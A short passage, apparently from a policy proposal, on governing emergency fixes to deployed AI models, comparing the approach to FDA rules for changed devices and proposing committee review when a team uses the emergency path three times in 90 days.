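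Product teams will be tempted to call a launch a repair, or to add a new feature to a real repair. Under the FDA's guidance on changed devices, if one change needs a new clearance, the manufacturer may still make the others immediately, provided they can work independently of it. An AI developer could likewise release the repair and hold back the feature. If the two can't be separated, both should go through the ordinary approval process, and the company can take the faulty model offline while it waits.

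If a team uses the emergency path three times in 90 days, either its models are reaching users with too many faults or the ordinary review is too slow for routine repairs. The committee should find out which before it allows a fourth use.
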